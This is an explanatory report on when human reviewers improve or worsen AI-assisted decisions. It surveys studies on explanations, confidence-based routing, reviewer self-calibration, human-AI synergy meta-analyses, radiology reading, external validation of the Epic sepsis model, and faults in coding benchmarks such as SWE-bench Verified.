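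Explanations are not always so helpful. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Explanations from a language model made people follow its predictions more, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not make people's decisions detectably more accurate. One likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check the steps of a logical argument against the question, which they can't do with a story about why a student will probably fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this reading. In its question-answering task, the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

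### Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation can also use confidence scores without showing them to anyone, by accepting the AI's high-confidence answers and sending the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. It checked each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached that verdict, and these scores were fairly well calibrated.

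The researchers sent each sentence with confidence of 62% or less to several online workers and took the majority verdict. The figures for the other sentences and the numbers of errors can be calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Confidence above 62% | Confidence of 62% or less | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,638 | 280 | 1,918 |
| AI accuracy | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
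| Workers' accuracy | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI errors | 125 | 111 | 236 |

The workers were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. Combining the two in this way raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The true gain may be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. However, other cut-offs also raised accuracy.

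More than half of the AI's errors were on sentences above the cut-off, which no person would check. Sending all the sentences above the cut-off to the workers too would have made the results worse, because the workers were right on only 82% of them. To catch these errors, an organisation would need reviewers who are better than the AI on such sentences, or another way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

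The researchers then tested which kind of help to give workers on the low-confidence sentences. Some workers saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This evidence helped them on the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, where they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance.

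Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. People also did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdict with only a confidence score. The score adds little at this stage because people see only sentences on which the AI has low confidence. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when workers saw only the evidence and, as before, the majority verdict of several workers was used.

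This advantage did not last. In a later round, after the workers had practised, their individual accuracy without help on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence then made no detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. Experienced referees and radiologists may be more like these workers after practice than before it, so an employer would have to test any such display on its own staff and repeat the test as they improve.

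## The reviewer's own accuracy compared with the AI's

A referee who knows only that a drafting tool is right on 70% of resignation appeals can't tell when to overrule it, because that also depends on the referee's own accuracy. If the referee alone would be right on 80% of those appeals, the referee's view should usually prevail when the two disagree, but if the referee would be right on only 60%, the tool's should. On a yes-or-no question, whoever is more accurate on that kind of case is more likely to be right in a disagreement, even if their errors overlap, because the cases that both get right count equally towards both scores.

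Reviewers need to know both their own accuracy and the AI's on the same cases, but evaluators usually supply only the AI's. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who Should I Trust* that many systems encourage people to doubt the AI whenever its confidence is low. This is bad advice when the reviewer is even less likely than the AI to be right.

### How well people judge their own accuracy

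The loan study raised the possibility that people who reject good advice overestimate their own skill. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 online workers, who answered two sets of six logic questions with help from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. The table shows the results from the first set.

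| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves rejected most of the advice that would have helped them. But part of this pattern comes from how overestimation was measured, because someone who is unlucky on six questions gets a low score and is then more likely to have overestimated it.

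Between the two sets, about half the participants worked through four questions and were given the right answers and explanations of their mistakes. Among the 87 of them whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error in the estimate fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves improved in accuracy from 46% to 51%, which could be chance. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He et al. suggest that this second group came to feel superior to the AI. Luck is at least as good an explanation, because people who do unusually well on the first set tend to do worse on the next, whatever happens in between.

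In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), 94 participants predicted people's incomes and rated their confidence in each prediction before seeing an AI's answer. Those whose confidence poorly matched their accuracy made more final errors, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But the study counted every wrong final answer, including mistakes people would have made without the AI, so participants who were bad at the task could have produced the same result.

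The paper also describes a way to show people their own record. After each answer, they see whether they were overconfident or underconfident, and a later chart compares their accuracy with their confidence in five bands. A benefits office could build a similar record if referees wrote down their view of each appeal before opening the draft and somebody later established the right ruling, though establishing the ruling is harder. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted how much they relied on a language model after a few rounds in which they learned the right answers, but notes that such feedback may be rare, late or missing in real settings.

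### Deciding which cases people should handle

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared people's accuracy with an AI's at every level of the AI's confidence. The task was to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of them were.

1. **Calibrate the AI.** The researchers asked GPT-4o, without internet access, whether each statement was true. They took the probability it assigned to the word "true" and calibrated it against the known answers. Call the result *x*.
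2. **Measure people's accuracy at each *x*.** In July 2024, 1,501 US adults judged 30 statements each. They saw *x*, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. The share they got right at a given *x* is *V*(*x*).
3. **Compare the two.** Someone who just follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person should decide the case if *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and otherwise the AI should.
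4. **Choose what to show people.** The designer can reveal *x*, hide it, or group several values together and show their average.
5. **Test the predictions.** In September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

In symbols, the best accuracy available at a given *x*, if people see it, is:

*W*(*x*) = max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

These are some of the estimates from the first experiment:

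| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when *x* was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. They could see the AI's answer, so they could have matched its performance when it was confident by copying it.

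The fourth step depends on the shape of *V*. Suppose half of a group of statements have an *x* of 24% and the other half have an *x* of 81%. People who see the exact figure for each statement are right on 73% of the first half and 79% of the second, or 76% overall. If they see only the group's average *x*, about 53%, their accuracy falls to about 63%. *V* curved upwards in this way across its whole range, so the best policy was to show people the exact probability on every case they decided.

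This reasoning assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The second experiment tested that assumption by showing people averages over many cases.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three averages | 73.2% | 72.5% |
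| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see *x* | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The largest error was for people working without AI, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people.

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of cases, slightly more than people got right when they reviewed every case with its help. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's probability on those remaining cases added almost nothing. People helped because they had knowledge the AI lacked on the cases where its confidence was low.

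### Overconfidence and distrust

Participants gave the AI's probabilities too little weight in their decisions. They may have distrusted the AI or overrated their own evidence, and the remedy depends on the reason. To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers participants gave without AI to estimate how informative their own evidence was. They then examined how participants combined that evidence with the AI's probability when it was shown.

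A simplified version of the model uses odds. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, then:

odds that the statement is true = (odds from the AI)ᵇ × (odds from own evidence)ᶜ

A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *c* = 1. A value below 1 means the person gives that source too little weight, and a value above 1 means too much. The fact-checkers had a *b* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1.6, so they gave slightly too little weight to the AI and far too much to their own evidence. An earlier study led by Agarwal found a *b* of 0.26 and a *c* of 0.87 for professional radiologists, who weighted their own evidence about right but largely ignored the AI.

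Suppose a person's own evidence makes a statement 60% likely to be true and the AI's estimate is 35%. The correct combined probability is 45%, so the person should answer "false". The fact-checkers' weights give 54% and the radiologists' give 55%, so both groups would answer "true", but for different reasons.

Using a more flexible model, the researchers estimated that removing the fact-checkers' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Simpler evidence also indicates overconfidence, since statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time.

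Such people need to know how often they themselves are wrong. Telling them that the AI is more accurate than they think would do little good, since they already trust it about as much as they should. For radiologists like those in the earlier study, the AI's test results would be more useful. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals generally know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, though two studies of very different tasks can't establish that. Even feedback may not teach people how often they are wrong, because the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and remained overconfident.

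People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. This is partly sensible, since checking is most useful where the AI's rating is close to 50%, and the quality of people's evidence fell only slightly. The drop was clearest on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, where people's own evidence was 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer if they had seen the AI's rating.

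An August 2026 revision of the paper applies the same estimates of human accuracy to a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its probabilities and decided every case, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best split, with people deciding 13.9% of cases and the model deciding the rest, would reach 86.7%. The revision tested no new participants, so these predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same one from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the reference answers.

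### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Ma and colleagues tried to give people estimates of both their own and the AI's chance of being right on each case. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, first on 20 cases alone and then on 20 with an AI that was right 70% of the time. To estimate each participant's chance of being right, the researchers fitted a simple set of decision rules to the 20 unaided answers and let the participant correct the rules. They then applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers. The estimate was the share the rules got right, with the closest cases counting most.

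| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer, and both estimated chances of being right | 75.8% |
| AI's answer first if the AI was likelier to be right; otherwise only after the person had answered | 76.7% |
| AI's explanation, with its answer hidden if the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

All three ways of using the comparison beat both the AI alone and people alone, while the AI's confidence by itself made no difference. With fewer than 60 people in each group, only the 76.7% result was significantly better than the result for confidence alone. People improved because they followed fewer wrong recommendations.

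The method suits cases that fit in a short table of attributes, and would be much harder to apply to an appeal with hours of testimony. Ma and colleagues also warn that overestimating a physician's accuracy could make the physician falsely confident in a diagnosis. One participant said that seeing a higher figure for themselves than for the AI confirmed their opinion. An office could use a cruder version, such as showing a referee's record on dismissals and resignations next to the tool's.

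### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
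| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The last two rows are the most useful for planning a review. Adding AI improved results when people were the stronger side, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was stronger. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no detectable effect on average.

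Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They point to Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with written warnings, where the AI was right 73% of the time. When identifying birds, people scored 81% without the AI and 90% with it. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% without the AI and 69% with it, which was worse than the AI scored alone.

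The results behind these averages vary widely, and most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten gave participants the right answers as they went along. Where people got explanations without such feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they got both, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although that estimate rests on 24 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

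*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As with older AI, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the studies did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors in the data are likely.

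### Two studies of radiologists

Most of this evidence comes from lay people, but Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Each radiologist looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on the same 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had flagged something that was not an aneurysm.

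| Readers | Sensitivity without AI | With AI | Specificity without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Three qualified radiologists | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Three qualified neuroradiologists | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The trainees gained the most from the AI and were also the most easily misled by it. Their fall in specificity could be chance (*p* = 0.20), but their ratings of the spots the AI wrongly flagged also suggest that it misled them. They rated these spots as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The neuroradiologists did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

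The trainees' perfect sensitivity also calls for caution. The researchers chose scans on which the AI had flagged something, so a trainee could score well by following the flags, and the study provides little evidence about aneurysms that the AI misses. Before the first session, the researchers also showed readers five correct AI findings to build trust in the tool. A trainee who had seen only those examples had no reason to expect false flags on half the scans, a rate the researchers had created. With three readers in each group, one unusual reader could change the results considerably.

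In the second study, the radiologists had better information about the AI because they had received a one-page summary of its performance and common failures beforehand. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The second readers saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

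| First reader | Accuracy of first reading | Final accuracy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The second readers improved the AI's results much more than their colleagues', but the AI's first readings were less accurate, and its results were still worse after review. The second readers were more likely to reach the correct decision when the first reading came from the AI than when an equally accurate one came from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who the first reader was, compared with 13.6% when they did not. This makes sense because a summary of the AI's failures is hard to apply when the marks might be a colleague's.

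The second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses, and in 13 readings they dismissed a cancer the AI had correctly marked. Their final accuracy was 80.8%, lower than the 84.5% the first group of radiologists averaged alone. The AI's marks may have misled the four second readers, or these radiologists may have been less accurate to begin with. Sossavi and colleagues did not test them alone, so it is unclear which is true.

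In this sample, 85 of the 220 women (39%) had cancer, compared with about 0.6% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who see cancer that often may be more alert and more willing to believe a mark. After reweighting the results to the ordinary cancer rate, the researchers estimated that 208 of every 1,000 women would be called back after an AI first reading and 168 after a human one. Reweighting corrects for the mix of patients, but it can't show how the radiologists would behave if nearly every mammogram were normal. The radiologists also worked without the earlier mammograms they would usually have for comparison.

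### Reviewers who are weaker than the AI

As AI improves, more reviewers will be less accurate than the system they review, but they can still check parts of its work. A referee who decides appeals less accurately than the tool can notice that a statute has been repealed or a document is missing, and may remember testimony that never reached the record. Reviewers may also remain more accurate on some kinds of case, as the fact-checkers were where GPT-4o was unsure.

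The argument against keeping the review is that a weaker reviewer who is free to overrule the AI will probably make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own. The meta-analysis found this effect on average, and the projection for GPT-5.6 Sol implies a loss of more than three percentage points. The review also takes time and, when it adds nothing, gives the people affected a false sense of protection.

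The argument for keeping human review rests partly on concerns other than accuracy. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) stress that some decisions need a clear record of who contributed what, and that an evaluation should consider whether people keep their skills and independence. A claimant who loses benefits may reasonably want a person to answer for the ruling. These are good reasons to make a person responsible, but they don't require that person to replace the AI's answer with a less reliable one.

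An organisation can keep the reviewer and have a more expert colleague check only the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree. If the AI is 90% accurate, the reviewer is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the colleague would see eight of the AI's ten errors in every 100 cases. If the errors overlap as much as they did in Shi and colleagues' data, the colleague would see only three.

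The reviewer could still overrule the AI on grounds that someone else can verify, such as the repealed statute, and refer everything else. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.22), but this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better joint results, though again without proof that it caused them. An office that tries this should compare its final rulings with those of the AI alone, since a weaker reviewer's referrals are worthwhile only if they lead to enough corrections.

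## Whether a test result applies to the work under review

A referee who compares their own accuracy with a drafting tool's usually takes the tool's figure from a test someone else ran months earlier on other appeals. That figure can be correct for the test but wrong for the drafts the referee is reviewing. Yin and colleagues point out one reason, which is that the data developers use to build and test a model may look very different from the cases in real use.

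### Small samples

If a tool gets 90 of 100 test cases right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. Statisticians can calculate this range with a formula called the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of right answers in *n* cases, the range is:

[*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

Over many tests, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way contain the true accuracy. The last column of the table gives the matching range for the break-even ratio of correction rate to spoiling rate.

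| Right answers | Plausible accuracy | Plausible break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 2.3 to 35 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 4.7 to 17 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 7.3 to 11 |

If a reviewer is nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one, they can't tell from a 100-case test whether their review helps. It helps if the tool's true accuracy is 83%, but makes the results worse if it is 94%.

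Samples shrink further when evaluators break them down by kind of case. Suppose ten of the test appeals involved people who resigned for medical reasons, and the tool got all ten right. The chance of no errors in *n* cases, at an error rate of *e*, is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so a tool that is wrong on 26% of such appeals would still get all ten right about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence, evaluators would need 299 cases without an error.

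These ranges account only for the luck of which cases the evaluators drew. A larger sample doesn't help if the reviewer's cases are of a different kind from the ones tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 50%.

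Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 63%, with a plausible range of 62% to 64% (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The large sample made the range narrow, but it applied only to their hospital and their definition of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) that outside tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 47% to 83%.

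University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic calculated its own figure by identifying sepsis from billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. The Michigan figure is the relevant one for a doctor using the model to decide which untreated patients to examine.

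The alerts were not much use to doctors. The model flagged 18% of stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Among patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients, so the absence of an alert was almost no reassurance.

Those results are out of date for many hospitals, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

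| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False discovery rate | 87% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 65% to 84%. But the same score still means different things in different systems. At these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert only in Michigan. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan would find that alerts were wrong 87% of the time instead of 75%.

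The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably. Wong and colleagues excluded them because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

The alerts may also have influenced the answers the researchers scored them against. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

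### Averages that hide the reviewer's cases

Evaluators can avoid that problem by running a model without showing anyone its alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with version 2 on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 94% under a definition based on Medicare's hospital quality measure, 89% under the one most common in clinical research, and 85% under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track the disease.

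The mix of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the research definition was 75%, well below the overall 89%. People who were plainly not septic and went home probably raised the overall figure a lot. A doctor on a ward never sees those people, so the 75% is the figure that applies to the doctor's patients.

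A result can also depend on what evaluators count as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for days has hundreds. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed sepsis. That gave an AUC of 86% and about six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 62%, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

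The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it discards false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Staff have to respond to those alarms too, so a nurse should expect closer to 24 false alerts than six. The two methods don't always differ this much. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and found an AUC of 84%. They had trained the model on their own hospitals' records, while Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version.

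### Changed versions

A doctor who reads the better results for version 2 still has to find out which version their hospital runs. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still used version 1. Even two hospitals that run version 2 may be using different models, if only one of them trained it on local records.

A language model's test score also depends on the surrounding software, which controls what documents and tools the model can use and how long it can work on a task. According to a note on *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of coding results from the research group Epoch AI, the group significantly upgraded this software in February 2026. Scores from January and March may therefore differ even for the same model. Settings also affect scores, and published comparisons often show each model at its best setting, which an office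 may not be paying for.

A Nevada referee would need to know whether the department measured the drafting tool's success rate before or after fixing the two faults found in testing.

A repair can also introduce errors in new places. Suppose an update to the tool in the invented test fixes 15 of its 20 wrong drafts but introduces mistakes into ten that were right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%, but two-thirds of the remaining errors are new, and a referee who has learned the tool's old weaknesses will look in the wrong places. An agency can detect the new errors by rerunning its old test cases after every update. It should also add new cases each time, because developers may have used the old ones to make the repairs.

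### Faulty tests

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of how well AI can program. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. The change counts as correct if it passes automatic tests that the model can't see.

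In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that required details a correct solution doesn't need. In one problem, the tests accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

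The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, even if all 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit are sound. Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original fix for every problem. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into models' training data. It tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Overly strict tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so a reviewer can't tell whether the best model's real ability is higher or lower than its score of 80.9% suggests.

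OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Some of those passes may be for bad work, because some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes through. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and an audit by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found it in 4.1%. It is the most dangerous fault for a code reviewer because the model gets credit for changes the reviewer should reject.

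### Tests closer to the reviewer's decision

The maintainers of a software project decide whether to merge a proposed change, or make it part of the project. They may reject code that passes every automatic test, for example because it ignores the project's conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition (2026) presented a benchmark based on whether maintainers would merge a change. Cognition released a harder version in October.

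For the new version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Other solutions earn a weighted score for the criteria they meet. The instructions leave things out, as real requests do. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a good solution fixes both. A reviewer can apply the same criterion by checking related code for the bug.

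Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports a top score of 45.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. These scores combine the share of solutions that cleared every blocking criterion with the credit those solutions earned, so they don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge. For example, a model would score about 45.5% if 60% of its solutions cleared every blocking criterion and earned 76% of the available credit on average. A reviewer would learn more from the 60% than from the combined score.

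The benchmark may also be stricter than maintainers usually are. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that that change had missed. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

Results do not always carry over even between versions of the same benchmark. On FrontierCode 1.1, the model SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 47.5%. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell to 23.9% and Gemini 4 Argon to 26.3%, which reversed their order. A company that chose a model based on the first scores might have chosen differently a few months later, and neither version tested the models on the company's own code.

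### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people, however quickly the AI works. Evaluators time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is:

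chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50% for any value of *b*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

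A reviewer can't work out from the horizon alone how often the model succeeds on shorter tasks. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models that both have a horizon of 27 hours.

| Time a person needs | Success if *b* = 1 | Success if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 84% |
| 3 hours | 90% | 75% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 108 hours | 20% | 33% |

On three-hour tasks, one model fails one time in ten and the other fails one time in four. If the reviewer also knew how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, they could work out the success rate for tasks of a given length. That rate is an average, so it would not show which outputs are wrong.

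The kind of task matters too. A Nevada referee needs far less than 27 hours to write a ruling unaided, but METR's tasks mostly involve software. Models did worse when METR tried tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding an appeal that depends on whether a witness is believable may be more like those tasks than like programming.

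### Guessing from one answer to the next

Reviewers without a suitable test often try the AI on a few questions and guess from its answers what else it can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another question, across 79 kinds of task.

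People's guesses followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities often followed different ones. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions people chose to give them. This is probably because people who see a strong model's impressive answers trust it with important questions it can't handle, but are put off using a weak model by its obvious mistakes.

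In people, success on a hard task is evidence of success on an easier one because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a difficult point of tax law can usually add up a column of figures. Suppose a person is given many pairs of questions and gets the harder one right 60% of the time and the easier one 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two results. A right answer to the harder question then raises the chance of a right answer to the easier one from 80% to 96%. If an AI has the same success rates but a correlation of only 0.05, the chance rises to 82%. A reviewer who expects the human pattern will therefore put the AI's risk of error on the easier question at 4% when it is 18%.

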